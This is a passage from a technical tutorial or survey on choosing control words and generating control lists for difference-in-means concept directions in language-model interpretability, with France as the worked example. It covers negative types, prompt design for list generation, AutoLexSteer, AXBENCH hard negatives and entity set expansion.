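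Close neighbours are also few. The formula in the previous section gives a cosine between the difference in means and France's own part of 0.94 with eight controls and 0.82 with two. The formula also assumes right angles, which is least plausible for neighbours. In a short list, each control has a large effect on the result. If Belgium is one of two controls, half of whatever the model represents about Brussels and the European institutions is subtracted from the France direction.

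### Four kinds of negative

Concepts can be close in several ways, and the sentence pairs in *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) offer a useful way to tell these apart. In each pair, one sentence attributes a property to a concept that has it, and the other attributes it to a concept that doesn't, called the negative. *XCOMPS* extends an English dataset called COMPS to 17 languages. It keeps the 521 concepts and three kinds of related negatives from COMPS, and adds random negatives. The third column of the table below gives the negatives for "A toaster is used for heating food," and the last column applies the scheme to France.

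| Kind of negative | Relation to the target | Instead of "toaster" | Instead of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | Same broad category | Coffee maker | Japan |
| Shared-property | Has other properties in common | Refrigerator | Quebec |
| Co-occurrence | Appears in similar contexts | Kettle | Champagne |
| Random | None intended | Wren | Desk |

Lists of countries omit the words in the co-occurrence row. A direction computed from "France" minus other countries may respond to champagne, the Louvre and the Tour de France. It would then track French topics in general, and adding more countries to the controls would not reveal this. The possibility is worth checking because Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence alone produces much of the geometry of concepts. Using such words as controls would remove the French topics from the direction but keep what makes France a country. For most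 purposes, these words are probably more useful as test cases for a finished direction than as part of the average.

He et al. tested Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They prompted it to choose which concept has the property, compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences, and trained a probe on its activations. With all three methods, scores were high for random negatives and lower for the related kinds. They suggest that the model may rely on conspicuous cues instead of reasoning about the concepts.

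Ambiguous test sentences could explain some of the drop. A coffee maker and a kettle both heat something, so the "wrong" sentence is not always clearly wrong. The test also measures whether the model connects a concept to a property, which is different from telling France apart from Belgium. Still, random negatives were easy, so a France detector tested only against unrelated concepts such as desks and wrens has passed a very weak test.

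### How a negative rules out a reading

The logic of choosing which properties to remove is simple, and *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) explains it for images. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell from this one example what the word means.

Ogata and colleagues treat a concept as a set of attributes. Let $V^+$ be the attributes of the one positive example and $V_j^-$ those of the $j$-th negative example. Any non-empty set of attributes from $V^+$ could be the concept, unless some negative has all of them. The readings that remain are

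$$\mathcal{H} = \{\, h \subseteq V^+ : h \neq \emptyset,\; h \not\subseteq V_j^- \text{ for every } j \,\}$$

Suppose France has just three attributes: it is a country, European and French-speaking. They form seven possible readings.

- Japan, which is only a country, rules out "country" and leaves six.
- Germany rules out "country", "European" and the combination of the two. The four that remain all include "French-speaking".
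- Germany and Senegal together leave two readings, "European and French-speaking" and the same with "country" added.
- Belgium has all three attributes and rules out everything. A reading can survive only if France has a further attribute that Belgium lacks.

Ogata and colleagues tested how well vision-language models, which take both images and text, use negatives of this kind. The images were generated animals that varied in shape, texture and pattern, and one of these attributes defined the concept. Some negatives differed from the positive image only in the defining attribute, so a single negative ruled out the other two attributes. Others ruled out only one attribute each, so the model had to combine several. Models mostly did better with the first type. Gemma 4 31B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.711 with the first type and 0.621 with the second, where chance is 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon,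 the strongest model, scored 0.906 and 0.902, so having to combine negatives barely lowered its accuracy.

They also used photographs of 297 newly described species, with negatives from the same phylum, class, order, family or genus. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 with negatives from the same phylum and 0.757 with negatives from the same genus. The species it had to reject in the test came from the same group as the negatives, so the test also became harder as the negatives got closer. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that closer negatives are less useful for teaching. More negatives generally helped, most clearly for order, family and genus.

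One German example is enough to show that a word doesn't mean "European", but including Germany in a list of twenty control countries removes only a twentieth of "European" from a difference-in-means direction. A few well-chosen negatives have little effect on the average unless they make up much of the list. A trained probe comes closer to ruling out "European", because it has to separate France from Germany and can't use a feature they share to do it. This also makes the probe more sensitive to single controls, including bad ones.

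### Matching the controls to the claim

A researcher doesn't have to settle on one control set before recording anything. With activations for France, a hundred assorted words and the countries of the world, all the subtractions are available from the same recordings. Write $a_F$ for the activation on France, and $\bar a_E$, $\bar a_C$ and $\bar a_W$ for the averages over other European countries, all other countries and unrelated words. The sum down a hierarchy from the previous section then becomes

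$$a_F - \bar a_W = (a_F - \bar a_E) + (\bar a_E - \bar a_C) + (\bar a_C - \bar a_W)$$

Only the first bracket on the right contains France. The second is roughly "Europe" and the third is roughly "country". If steering with $a_F - \bar a_W$ has an effect, a researcher can steer with each of the three parts separately, keeping the length it has in the sum, to see which part produces the effect. If the third part alone has the same effect, the result is about countries. Because the model is nonlinear, the separate effects may not add up to the effect of the whole.

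| Claim or purpose | Controls | What stays in the direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can notice or name an injected concept | About a hundred varied, unrelated words | France, "Europe", "country" | The effect may come from a component that many words share |
| Steering can make the model write about France or take on a role | Unrelated words, or the same prompt without the concept | The whole concept, plus the effect of any extra text | Says little about France as opposed to Germany |
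| The model represents France differently from other countries | Many countries from every region | France and much of "Europe" | The result depends on the regional mix |
| The model distinguishes France from similar countries | European countries, including neighbours | What those countries lack | Few controls, and the French language partly disappears |
| The difference from the rest of Europe includes the French language | European countries where French has no official role, then the same list with French-speaking countries added | The language in the first case, less of it in the second | Belgium or Switzerland changes more than the language |
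| The direction tracks the country and not French topics in general | Other countries for the direction, and words such as "champagne" as test cases | France and the topics associated with it | Some overlap is legitimate, so there is no natural cut-off |

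## Getting the list from a language model

After choosing a kind of control, a researcher can have a language model list the names in seconds. When the concept is France and the controls are other countries, the United Nations' list of member states is a better source. It has 193 names, so removing France leaves 192 controls. Anyone can check the list, and it is the same on every run. Using it defines a country as a UN member state, which leaves out Taiwan and Kosovo.

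Language models can omit members even from short, well-documented lists. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) asked models for 37 closed lists, such as the countries of South America, the German states and the chemical elements. They supplied different beginnings for the models' answers and compared the finished lists with the correct ones. The answers were most complete and accurate when they began with the first member in the usual order, which for German states is alphabetical. When they began with several members in random order, the models left out more members and made more mistakes. For example, Gemma 3 12B tended to omit Bremen when its answer began with nine states in random order.

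Schrader and colleagues infer from the activations of Gemma 3 12B that earlier layers represent all members about equally, while later layers increasingly favour whichever comes next in the usual order. A shuffled beginning works against this sorting, so "Besides Japan, Peru and Kenya, which countries are there?" is probably a poor way to get a complete list. Most of their tests used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and a larger model might well name all 193 states. But checking this requires the official list, which makes the generated one redundant.

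### Categories without an official list

A language model is more useful for open categories such as fears, professions and ideologies. Nobody publishes a complete list of ideologies, and people disagree about what would belong on it.

WordNet is an intermediate option. A researcher can look up the target's parent in the hierarchy and use the parent's other children as controls. The result is reproducible, and every entry has a definition. However, WordNet mixes common words with rare ones. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley et al., 2026) used it to find words related to "betrayal" and "ambiguity", and the final lists include "perfidy" and "equivocation". If prompts contain such words, rarity becomes an unwanted difference between the target and its controls. WordNet also covers only English, and many languages have no comparable database.

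For open categories, we shouldn't expect a generated list to match a reference work. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model-written lists with 30 headings from the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus. At best, about one generated term in three appeared under the corresponding heading. None of the model's cross-references for "Greatness" ("Power", "Influence", "Eminence" and "Excellence") matched those in the thesaurus, which include "Infinity", "Importance" and "Superiority".

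The two sources would give different control sets, and so different directions, for the same target. The model's terms aren't wrong, and the language has changed since 1911. If an open category has two plausible sources, it makes sense to compute a direction with each and check how similar the two directions are.

### Writing the request

The request should begin with the category and its level, because "countries", "European countries" and "places" are all reasonable categories for France. If the request is only for "things similar to France", the generator picks the category and may pick a different one for each entry.

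Next, the request needs to state a test for membership in the category. "Country" could include Scotland, the Soviet Union or the European Union, while "a current member state of the United Nations" excludes all three. For an open category such as professions, the researcher has to write the test. One option is "work that people do for pay and that has its own name", which excludes hobbies and employers.

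The exclusions cover other names for the target, its parts, and things it contains, such as "the French Republic", "Brittany" and "the Louvre" for France. Using these as controls would subtract part of the concept of France. The request should also exclude any kinds of the target, such as "poodle" when the target is "dog".

Structured output, usually a JSON array (a list in square brackets that a program can read), keeps comments and numbering out of the data. Specifying one form for the names also helps, because if some entries are "Japan" and others "the Republic of Kenya", the prompts will differ in more than the country.

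The number of entries depends on the category. A generator can write a closed list in one go, but long open lists usually need batches, with a reminder of what the list already contains. For example, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in batches of 50, and gave it up to 600 earlier entries not to repeat. The instructions told the model to skip any entry it was unsure about, even if the batch fell short of 50. The requests for a category stopped when a batch added fewer than eight new names or the category reached about 2,000.

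The ceiling matters because a generator that must list 50 names when only 30 good ones remain will probably stretch the category or invent something. The rule about unsure entries has the drawback of favouring famous ones. The reminder could also cause problems, since its unordered sample of earlier entries resembles the shuffled beginnings that Schrader and colleagues tested. They put theirs in the model's answer instead of the instructions, so the effect may not carry over.

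Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which suits a closed list. For an open category, a higher temperature produces more variety between batches but also more odd entries. Dividing the category and filling each part separately also adds variety. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds 450 concepts, spanning 20 semantic categories, to Lindsey's original 50, and a generator could work through a similar scheme one category at a time.

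The researcher should record the generator's exact version, the full prompt, the settings, the date and the raw output. A provider may change or withdraw the model, and at a high temperature even the same model will produce a different list next time. The saved list is therefore part of the dataset. It is best to finalize it before looking at any activations, because the researcher may otherwise be tempted to keep generating lists until one gives a clean result.

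### An example for France

The following prompt applies these rules to France. An official list would be better than the generator's here, but it also makes the generator's answer easy to check by comparing the two.

```
List the countries of the world other than France.

The category is sovereign states that exist today. The list includes only members of the United Nations and leaves out regions, cities, dependent territories, former states and international organisations.

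Do not include:
- France under any other name, such as "French Republic"
- any part of France, including its overseas territories
- anything located in France or typical of it, such as the
  Louvre or champagne
- a second name for a country that is already on the list

Use the common English short name of each country, without "the".
Write the names in alphabetical order.
Return at most 192 names. You may return fewer.
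Leave out any entry if you are not certain that it meets every condition.

Return only a JSON array of strings, with no comments.
Format: ["Name 1", "Name 2", "Name 3"]
```

One request at temperature zero should be enough. The prompt asks for all countries, even if the study needs only forty, so that the researcher can draw the forty in code and document how. If the prompt asked for only forty, the model would choose them in a way nobody could inspect. Alphabetical order suits a complete list, given the findings of Schrader and colleagues, but a partial list in alphabetical order might include only countries up to G. The format line uses placeholders because a real country could influence how the model continues the list.

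For an open category, most lines of the prompt need new content. If the target is "fear of marriage", the category could be "fears", and the membership test could be "a fear of one specific kind of thing, event or situation". The exclusions would include "gamophobia" (another name for the target), "fear of wedding vows" (too close to a part of it) and "fear of commitment" (broader than the target). Alphabetical order would no longer be required, and the ceiling would apply to each batch. Leaving the target out of the prompt and deleting it from the answer afterwards may also help, because naming it could bias the generator towards the concepts most closely associated with it.

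### Published requests

*Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Wysoczańska, Vobecky and colleagues, 2024) uses programs that label each part of an image with whichever word on a list fits best. If the list contains only "boat", the programs label the whole image "boat", so the researchers add control words such as "water" for the other parts. To get these words, they asked the language model Mixtral 8x7B Instruct for objects that can surround the target object in an image, excluding its synonyms, parts and contents (such as "wine" for "bottle").

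This request has useful exclusions, but it calls for co-occurring words rather than members of the same category. For France, a language model would probably list the Eiffel Tower, wine and cheese.

The exclusions were also imperfect. For "wall", the generator returned "door" and "window". For "vegetation", it returned "tree" and "grass", which are kinds of vegetation. The request had not ruled out kinds of a concept. Wysoczańska and colleagues did not filter the answers, so these words went into the comparison.

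Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small models to report which of several sentences had received an injected concept vector. They needed many concepts for this, so they asked GPT-4.1 mini for concrete, vivid nouns from varied domains such as food, tools, space and geology. The prompt asked for single capitalised words in a JSON array and included a sample of the words already in use. They ran batches of 50 at temperature 0.9, eight at a time, and removed duplicates afterwards, which was necessary because no prompt could include the words from other batches running at the same time.

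The resulting 500 nouns served as targets, and a separate set of 50 baseline words, such as "Jackets" and "Gondolas", served as controls. A request for variety suits both roles, but it would not produce same-category controls. The request also does not equalise token counts, because a single word can consist of several tokens.

| | Wysoczańska and colleagues | Hahami and colleagues | *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* |
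|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the list | Controls for one target | Targets | Entities for questions about facts |
| Request | Objects found around the target | Concrete nouns from many domains | Well-known members of one category, with attributes |
| Exclusions | Synonyms, parts, contents | Words in use and near-duplicates | Earlier entries and doubtful ones |
| Amount | No fixed number | 500, in batches of 50 | Up to about 2,000 per category, in batches of 50 |
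| Cleaning | Format only | Removal of duplicates | Removal of entries with placeholders such as "unknown" |

Hahami and colleagues also had a generator write contrasting sentences for abstract concepts. The model answer in their prompt gives ten sentences about Fibonacci numbers and ten contrasting ones. Eight of the first ten contain the word "Fibonacci", but so do four of the contrasting ones, including "The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is arithmetic, not Fibonacci." If the word contributed equally wherever it occurred, the subtraction would remove half of that contribution. It is easy to make the mistake of mentioning the target in order to deny it, so a request for control sentences should forbid any mention of the target, including denials.

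None of the three studies tested how much the wording of its request mattered. However, Wysoczańska and colleagues did compare sources for the list. Besides the generated lists, they built lists of words that often occur together with the target in image captions, using statistics from a collection of about 400 million images. They scored each result by how well the labelled area overlapped with the correct one, as a percentage. These are the scores for one segmentation method, MaskCLIP, on street scenes (Cityscapes) and on varied scenes (ADE20K):

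| Words that compete with the target | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Only "background" | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| Generated list | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| List from captions | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| The dataset's own list of classes | 30.6 | 29.8 |

Whether the list was specific to the target mattered more here than whether it came from a generator or from captions. The dataset's own classes, the nearest equivalent of an official list, did best on both. This supports using an official list when one exists, although the task rewards covering whatever else is in the image rather than isolating a concept.

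They also tried WordNet as a filter for the lists from captions. Their standard filter used CLIP, the image-and-text model behind these methods, to drop words too similar to the target. Adding a WordNet filter for the target's synonyms, parts, kinds and parents left the ADE20K score at 25.2, and using it in place of the similarity filter lowered the score to 21.0. The WordNet filter evidently missed many unsuitable words. But a similarity filter could also delete words a researcher may want to keep, such as Belgium when the target is France.

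### AutoLexSteer, from target word to clue lists

AutoLexSteer automates the whole process, from choosing related words to producing the direction. Wang and colleagues built it to steer a model from one word to another, for instance from "treasury" to "bank", where "bank" is the target and "treasury" serves as the control.

They chose 15 common English nouns as targets, from concrete ones such as "clinic" to abstract ones such as "guilt". For each, they collected candidates from WordNet: the target's parents, its children, other children of the same parent, and other parts of the same whole. They ranked these by path similarity,

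$$s(t,c) = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between target $t$ and candidate $c$ in the hierarchy. Two children of the same parent are two steps apart and have a similarity of 1/3.

Path similarity alone was not enough, because synonyms could have high values and some good candidates had low ones. GPT-4o therefore rated every candidate from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether it belongs to the same domain as the target, whether it is distinct from the target, and whether someone guessing from clues could confuse the two. Averaging the ratings left 8 to 13 related words per target.

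Because the ratings are averaged, a near-synonym with a poor rating for distinctness can stay on the list if its other two ratings are high. Wang and colleagues considered using the lowest rating instead, but this more than halved the number of related words for abstract targets such as "luck". For a control set, a separate minimum rating for distinctness may still be worth the loss of some words. Applied to countries, the third criterion would favour Belgium and Spain over Peru, and so produce a list of close neighbours whether or not the researcher wanted one.

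The prompts never contain the target or the related word. They contain clues, as in a guessing game. For "bank", a list might be "money, finance, teller, account", and for "treasury", "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The first two clues fit both words and the last two fit only one. The shared clues keep both lists in the same domain, and the others carry the contrast. For each pair of words, GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists at temperature 0.9, in batches of ten. Four filters followed:

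1. A fixed set of rules dropped pairs with clues that gave the answer away, empty clues such as "thing" or "place", and lists of clearly different length. This removed about 18% of the pairs.
2. GPT-4o checked the rest against six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shared clues really fit both words. A pair had to pass all six in three separate runs.
3. A linear probe tried to tell the positive from the negative lists by the subject model's activations. Wang and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.70 on lists the probe had not seen. (The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive list above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)
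4. They merged pairs whose positive lists were nearly the same.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remained. The direction for "treasury" to "bank" is the difference in means between the two lists, taken at their last token.

One rule in the first filter rejects clues with a path similarity above 0.7 to either the target or the related word, to catch near-synonyms. With the formula above, similarity can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the rule catches only words that share a WordNet entry with one of those two words. Wang and colleagues give "belief" and "trust", with a similarity of 0.86, as an example of words that are too close, but the formula can't produce that value. Their related words for "belief" also include "trust".

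### What five related words add

Wang and colleagues tested each direction by adding it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations while the model completed sentences. Some sentence beginnings already suggested the target ("She needed a place to deposit her paycheck and update her balance at the"), some suggested a related word, and others suggested something unrelated. GPT-4o rated how clearly steering had moved each completion towards the target on a scale from 0 to 2. On 200 items, its judgments of success or failure matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time.

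They tested directions from one related word and averages of five such directions. For the averages, they added sentences suggesting related words that were not used to compute the averages.

| The sentence suggests | One related word | Five related words | Embedding baseline, five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 1.28 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| A related word used for the direction | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
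| An unseen related word | not tested | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the score in the first row rose similarly, from 1.18 to 1.32.

The first row is the hardest to interpret because the model was likely to write "bank" even without steering, and there is no unsteered score for comparison. Wang and colleagues kept a sentence only if a model completed it with the intended word in at least three of five samples, and in this row the intended word is the target. The second row is closer to what a reader would expect steering to mean. Its improvement from 0.66 to 0.79 is more impressive than it looks because the test with five words included sentences for all five, while the test with one word covered only that word.

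The gain from five words fits the argument for averaging over many controls. With "treasury" as the only related word, the direction worked on sentences that suggested "treasury" but often failed on sentences that suggested "lender" or "branch". For the three targets that Wang and colleagues examined, the directions from different related words had cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a remainder, all directions are equally long, and all these parts are at right angles. If the directions have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the average of $m$ of them has a cosine with the common part of

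$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.35$, this is 0.59 for one direction and 0.85 for five.

These results don't show that the control words need to be related to the target. The baseline in the last column doesn't test this, because it also changes the method. It subtracts the average embedding of the related words from that of the target, where embeddings are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Wang and colleagues then added the result at layer 11, where activations have a different structure, so it is unsurprising that this steered poorly and made the text much less fluent. The missing comparison is the original pipeline with unrelated words in place of "treasury" and "lender". The resulting direction would keep more of "finance", which might make it steer towards "bank" even better.

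The difference between 0.59 for unseen related words and 0.23 for unrelated ones shows that the direction works beyond the words used to build it, but this comparison has the same limitation. "Bank" is a plausible ending for a sentence about loans but not for one about a vaccine appointment, so a direction built from unrelated words might show a similar difference.

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison for behaviours. They built directions for refusing harmful requests and for honesty, and compared them with Contrastive Activation Addition, which also uses the model's internal activations. For refusal, their direction scored 1.66 on harmful requests against 1.36 for the older method, and caused fewer refusals of harmless ones (0.28 against 0.58). The results for honesty were similar. However, they picked the related words by hand, so these tests did not evaluate automatic selection.

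### A filter that selects on the outcome

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues remove one filter at a time. With all four filters, the score on sentences that suggest the target is 1.28. Without the final merging of duplicates it is 1.26, without the fixed rules 1.18, and without the GPT-4o check 1.11. Without the third filter, it falls to 0.84, and the score on unrelated sentences rises from 0.18 to 0.32. They report no such test for the three criteria for choosing related words, so how much those criteria contribute is unknown.

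The most important filter is the one that uses the subject model. It keeps a clue list only if the model's activations already separate the two sides. This is reasonable for someone who wants a working steering direction. The steering scores are not circular, because the filter did not use the evaluation sentences.

The filter is a problem for anyone who wants to find out whether the model distinguishes two concepts, such as guilt and shame. It removes the material on which the model shows no difference, so whatever remains will show one. Passing the filter isn't strong evidence either, because the two lists contain different clues. A probe might separate them by the presence of "confess" or "blush" without using a concept of guilt.

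If a researcher deletes every country that the subject model fails to separate from France, results on the remaining countries can't show that the model separates France from other countries. Filters that use only the names and their meanings avoid this problem. If a filter uses the subject model's activations, the researcher should report how many entries it removed and give the result with those entries included.

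## Entries that do not belong in the list

Suppose a generator lists twenty European countries to compare with France, and two of the names are wrong. Write $f$ for the fraction of wrong entries, $b$ for their average activation and $\bar a_K$ for the average of the correct controls. The whole list then averages $(1-f)\,\bar a_K + f\,b$, and the difference in means is

$$v = (a_F - \bar a_K) - f\,(b - \bar a_K)$$

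The first bracket is the direction that a clean list would give. Wrong entries subtract a fraction $f$ of whatever sets them apart from the correct controls. If they are disguised copies of France, $b$ equals $a_F$ and the formula becomes

$$v = (1-f)(a_F - \bar a_K)$$

If a fraction $f$ of the controls are copies of the target concept, the concept-specific signal is multiplied by $1-f$. Two copies of France among twenty controls make the France direction 10% shorter, but it still points the same way.

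Other errors do change the direction. The table below reuses the invented axes from earlier: "country", "Europe" and "France only". France is at (4, 2, 1), and the correct controls are at (4, 2, 0). A fourth axis represents whatever the wrong entries share and France lacks, such as being a city.

| Two wrong entries out of twenty | Their position | France minus the average | Length | Cosine with the France-only axis |
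|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of France | (4, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| France under a formal name | (4, 2, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0.9, −0.2) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Overseas parts of France | (4, 0, 0.5, 2) | (0, 0.2, 0.95, −0.2) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| European cities | (0, 2, 0, 4) | (0.4, 0, 1, −0.4) | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In this example, the cities distort the direction the most, but they are also the easiest to spot. Copies of France have little effect on steering if the researcher rescales $v$ to a standard length.

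Copies are more harmful in a test. Suppose a researcher projects every activation onto $v$ and measures how many standard deviations France lies from the mean of the controls. Even if the correct controls all had the same score, the copies would create spread and limit this distance to $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of controls that are copies. With two copies among twenty controls, France can't be more than 3 standard deviations away. Copies also harm a trained probe, because it can only separate France from "the French Republic" by their wording.

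### Other names for France, and its parts

A program that deletes "France" from the list will miss "French Republic", "République française" and "the Hexagon", a nickname for the mainland. Generators make the same mistake of listing something under another name even when the prompt already names it. GenExpan, a program from Huang, Ma and colleagues' *From Retrieval to Generation* (2024), uses the language model OPT 2.7B to extend a list from a few examples. Given "NHL" as one of three sports leagues, it later added "National Hockey League" as a new one. For open categories, the equivalent error is a near-synonym, such as "trust" in AutoLexSteer's list for "belief".

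To keep the target from appearing among the controls under another name, a researcher can write down its aliases before generating anything, including abbreviations, translations and older names, and then delete every entry that matches one. A second language model can catch aliases the researcher missed if it is asked about each entry separately ("Is this another name for France?").

Parts of France are harder to notice because they look like separate places. French Guiana is in South America and often has its own row in tables of countries, but it is an overseas part of France. Using it as a control removes some of the French language and French institutions from the direction for France and adds a little of "not South American". One such entry among 192 has almost no effect. But many datasets use the country codes of the International Organization for Standardization as a list of countries,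 and these cover 249 countries and territories, including a dozen French overseas territories. With that list, about 5% of the controls for France would be parts of France, while the United Nations' list of members includes none of them.

England is a similar case, although it isn't part of the target. If a list contains both England and the United Kingdom, whatever the model represents about England counts roughly twice. Whether England is a country depends on the definition, so the membership test in the request has to settle whether it belongs. One of GenExpan's test questions gives Poland, Japan and England as its three example countries, so listing England is consistent with ordinary usage.

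Wholes that contain the target, such as "Europe" and "the European Union", subtract extra European features. They also belong to a different category.

### Cities, continents and former countries

If a fraction $f$ of the controls are not countries, roughly that fraction of the "country" component stays in the France direction. This can matter even when $f$ is small, because the category component is often large. In the table, 10% of "country" is 0.4, compared with 1 for everything specific to France.

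Comparing the entries with an official list immediately shows which ones do not belong. If there is no official list, a second model can check whether each entry meets the membership test. For a list of countries, it's better to ask whether each entry is a country than whether it is a city, because Singapore and Monaco are both.

A language model may also list former countries. When Huang, Ma and colleagues gave GenExpan the examples Poland, Japan and England, it listed Czechoslovakia, which split in 1993. They suggest that the model had read older texts that call it a country. For the same reason, a subject model may well represent Czechoslovakia much as it represents Poland, in which case this entry would remove "country" from the direction as well as any other entry would. But it would also subtract features of former states, and it would count Czechs and Slovaks twice if Czechia and Slovakia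 are also on the list. A membership test with the words "exist today" excludes such entries in principle, but a dated official list does so reliably.

### Repeated entries

A list can include the same country under two names, such as "Ivory Coast" and "Côte d'Ivoire", or "Burma" and "Myanmar". It can also repeat a name exactly. A case study in *UltraWiki* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2024) shows a list of countries with Cape Verde at places 31 and 35. GenExpan listed "Major League Soccer" directly before "MLS".

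A repeated entry gives one country too much weight in the average, though it doesn't add anything from outside the category. If a list of twenty countries repeats one of them, that country fills two of the 21 entries and makes up 9.5% of the average instead of 5%. In a list of 192 countries, the effect of a repeat would be too small to notice.

Removing exact duplicates is easy, but finding variant spellings of a country's name requires a table that maps each spelling to the country's code. For an open category without codes, a second model can group entries that mean the same thing, and a person can check the groups.

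### Names with a second meaning

Some country names have other meanings. Georgia is also a US state, Jordan and Chad are also first names, and a turkey is a bird. Given the prompt "Tell me about Jordan", the subject model may compute something about a basketball player, or a mixture of the person and the country. Comparing the list with an official list of countries won't reveal this problem, because these entries belong on both.

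Suppose that roughly a quarter of the activation for each of these four names comes from the wrong meaning. Together they then equal one wrong entry, which is 0.5% of a list of 192 but 5% of a list of twenty. Ambiguity in the target's own name is a much greater risk. If the target is Turkey, everything the model represents about the bird would go into the direction at full weight.

To find ambiguous names, the researcher can ask a second model for other common meanings of each entry, or let the subject model continue the prompt and check which meaning it writes about. Deleting the ambiguous names is the simplest remedy, but it discards correct controls. Changing the frame for every prompt is usually better. "Tell me about the country Jordan" makes the intended meaning fairly clear, and because "the country" also appears in the France prompt, its effect largely cancels in the contrast. Using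 "Türkiye" instead of "Turkey" would rule out the bird, but the spelling is rarer and probably takes more tokens.

### How AXBENCH uses ambiguous words

Second meanings can also be useful in a test. Wu and colleagues use them in AXBENCH to check whether a detector responds to a concept or merely to words associated with it. GPT-4o mini builds these "hard negatives" in four steps:

1. It lists up to ten common English words closely related to the concept.
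2. For each word, it gives another common meaning that has nothing to do with the concept, or answers that there is none.
3. It compares this meaning with the concept, and with a set of existing concepts, and rejects it if there is any overlap in meaning, context or use.
4. It writes a response to some instruction that uses the word in its second meaning and avoids the original concept.

For France, the first step might produce "baguette", which is also a gemstone cut. The hard negative would be a text about jewellery that mentions a baguette diamond. A detector that scores this text highly is responding to the word "baguette" rather than to the concept of France.

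Wu and colleagues use hard negatives only for evaluation, so the hard negatives never enter the subtracted average. The third step would be much too strict for a list of control countries, because it would reject every control from the same category. France and Japan, for example, overlap because both are countries.

It's unclear how difficult the hard negatives were. A classifier that only counts words reached an average AUC of 0.914 on the evaluation texts, compared with 0.942 for difference in means. There may have been too few hard negatives to affect the score much, or the word counts may have picked up other regularities. Wu and colleagues say this classifier exploits statistical biases in model-written text.

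The negatives they use for training have a different weakness. They are the subject model's ordinary answers to sampled instructions, shared across all concepts, so nobody selects them to exclude a particular one. One concept is "Statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something," which ordinary answers must contain fairly often. By the arithmetic above, this overlap should mostly shorten the difference in means, which Wu and colleagues rescale to length one anyway.

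### When one wrong entry brings in others

Researchers worked on extending lists long before chatbots could do it. In entity set expansion, a user gives a program a few members of a category, called seeds, such as United States, China and Canada, and the program looks for more. Many of these programs work in rounds, in which they collect phrases that contain the seeds, add other names that occur in the same phrases, and use the longer list as seeds for the next round.

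The typical failure is semantic drift, in which one wrong entry leads to more. *Guiding Corpus-based Set Expansion by Auxiliary Sets Generation and Co-Expansion* (Huang, Xie et al., 2020) gives the example of Canada and Ontario, which share many contexts. If Ontario gets onto a list of countries, the phrases around it start to count as evidence for being a country, and other provinces can follow. A language model that writes a list in batches could drift in a similar way if each new prompt presents earlier entries as examples of the category. Repeating the membership test in every prompt and showing earlier entries only as names to avoid should reduce the risk.

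One remedy is to name the category. *Empower Entity Set Expansion via Language Model Probing* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, CGExpan, that had the language model BERT fill the blank in phrases like "___ such as China, India, and Japan" and used the answer to judge candidates. CGExpan also picked category names that fit the seeds, the examples it started with, less well. For United States, China and Canada, these included "state", "territory" and "island". CGExpan rejected a candidate if one of these names fit it better than "country" did. It rescored the whole list in every round, so it could still drop a wrong entry added earlier. A filter like this could also reject a correct entry such as Malta, which is an island as well as a country.

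GenExpan also generates a category name first. Two further steps correct the model's preference for common names and check the finished entries. The correction, called calibration, divides out the probability that the model gives a name without any context:

$$p'(y) = p(y)\,\hat p(y)^{-\mu}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the next token $y$ after the real prompt, $\hat p(y)$ is its probability after a prompt with blanks in place of the category and examples, and $\mu$ is a setting between 0 and 1. GenExpan's list of Chinese provinces included the well-known cities Shenzhen and Guangzhou when it ran without calibration. Calibration moved less common but correct names, such as Inner Mongolia, up the list.

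The final check works in reverse, with the model computing how probable the category name and the original seeds are after each entry, as in "Peru is one of the countries". Both programs were tested on the same 11 categories, eight from Wikipedia and three from news articles. The scores are mean average precision over the first 50 names, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and falls more for errors near the top.

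| Program | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| GenExpan, examples only | 78.5 | 72.9 |
| With calibration | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| With the category name | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| With both | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| With both and the reverse check | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| CGExpan, no category names | 85.9 | 78.7 |
| With the category name | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| With the category name and rival categories | 90.2 | 95.5 |

Naming the category helped both programs on both collections, and the name is easy to add to a prompt. Without it, GenExpan had listed "USA" and "Canada" as sports leagues, probably because one of the examples was "American League". GenExpan used the same model to generate entries and to check them, so the gain from the reverse check is a good reason to verify entries one at a time after generation. However, the check also ranks entries by their similarity to the seeds, so not all of the gain comes from removing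 non-members.

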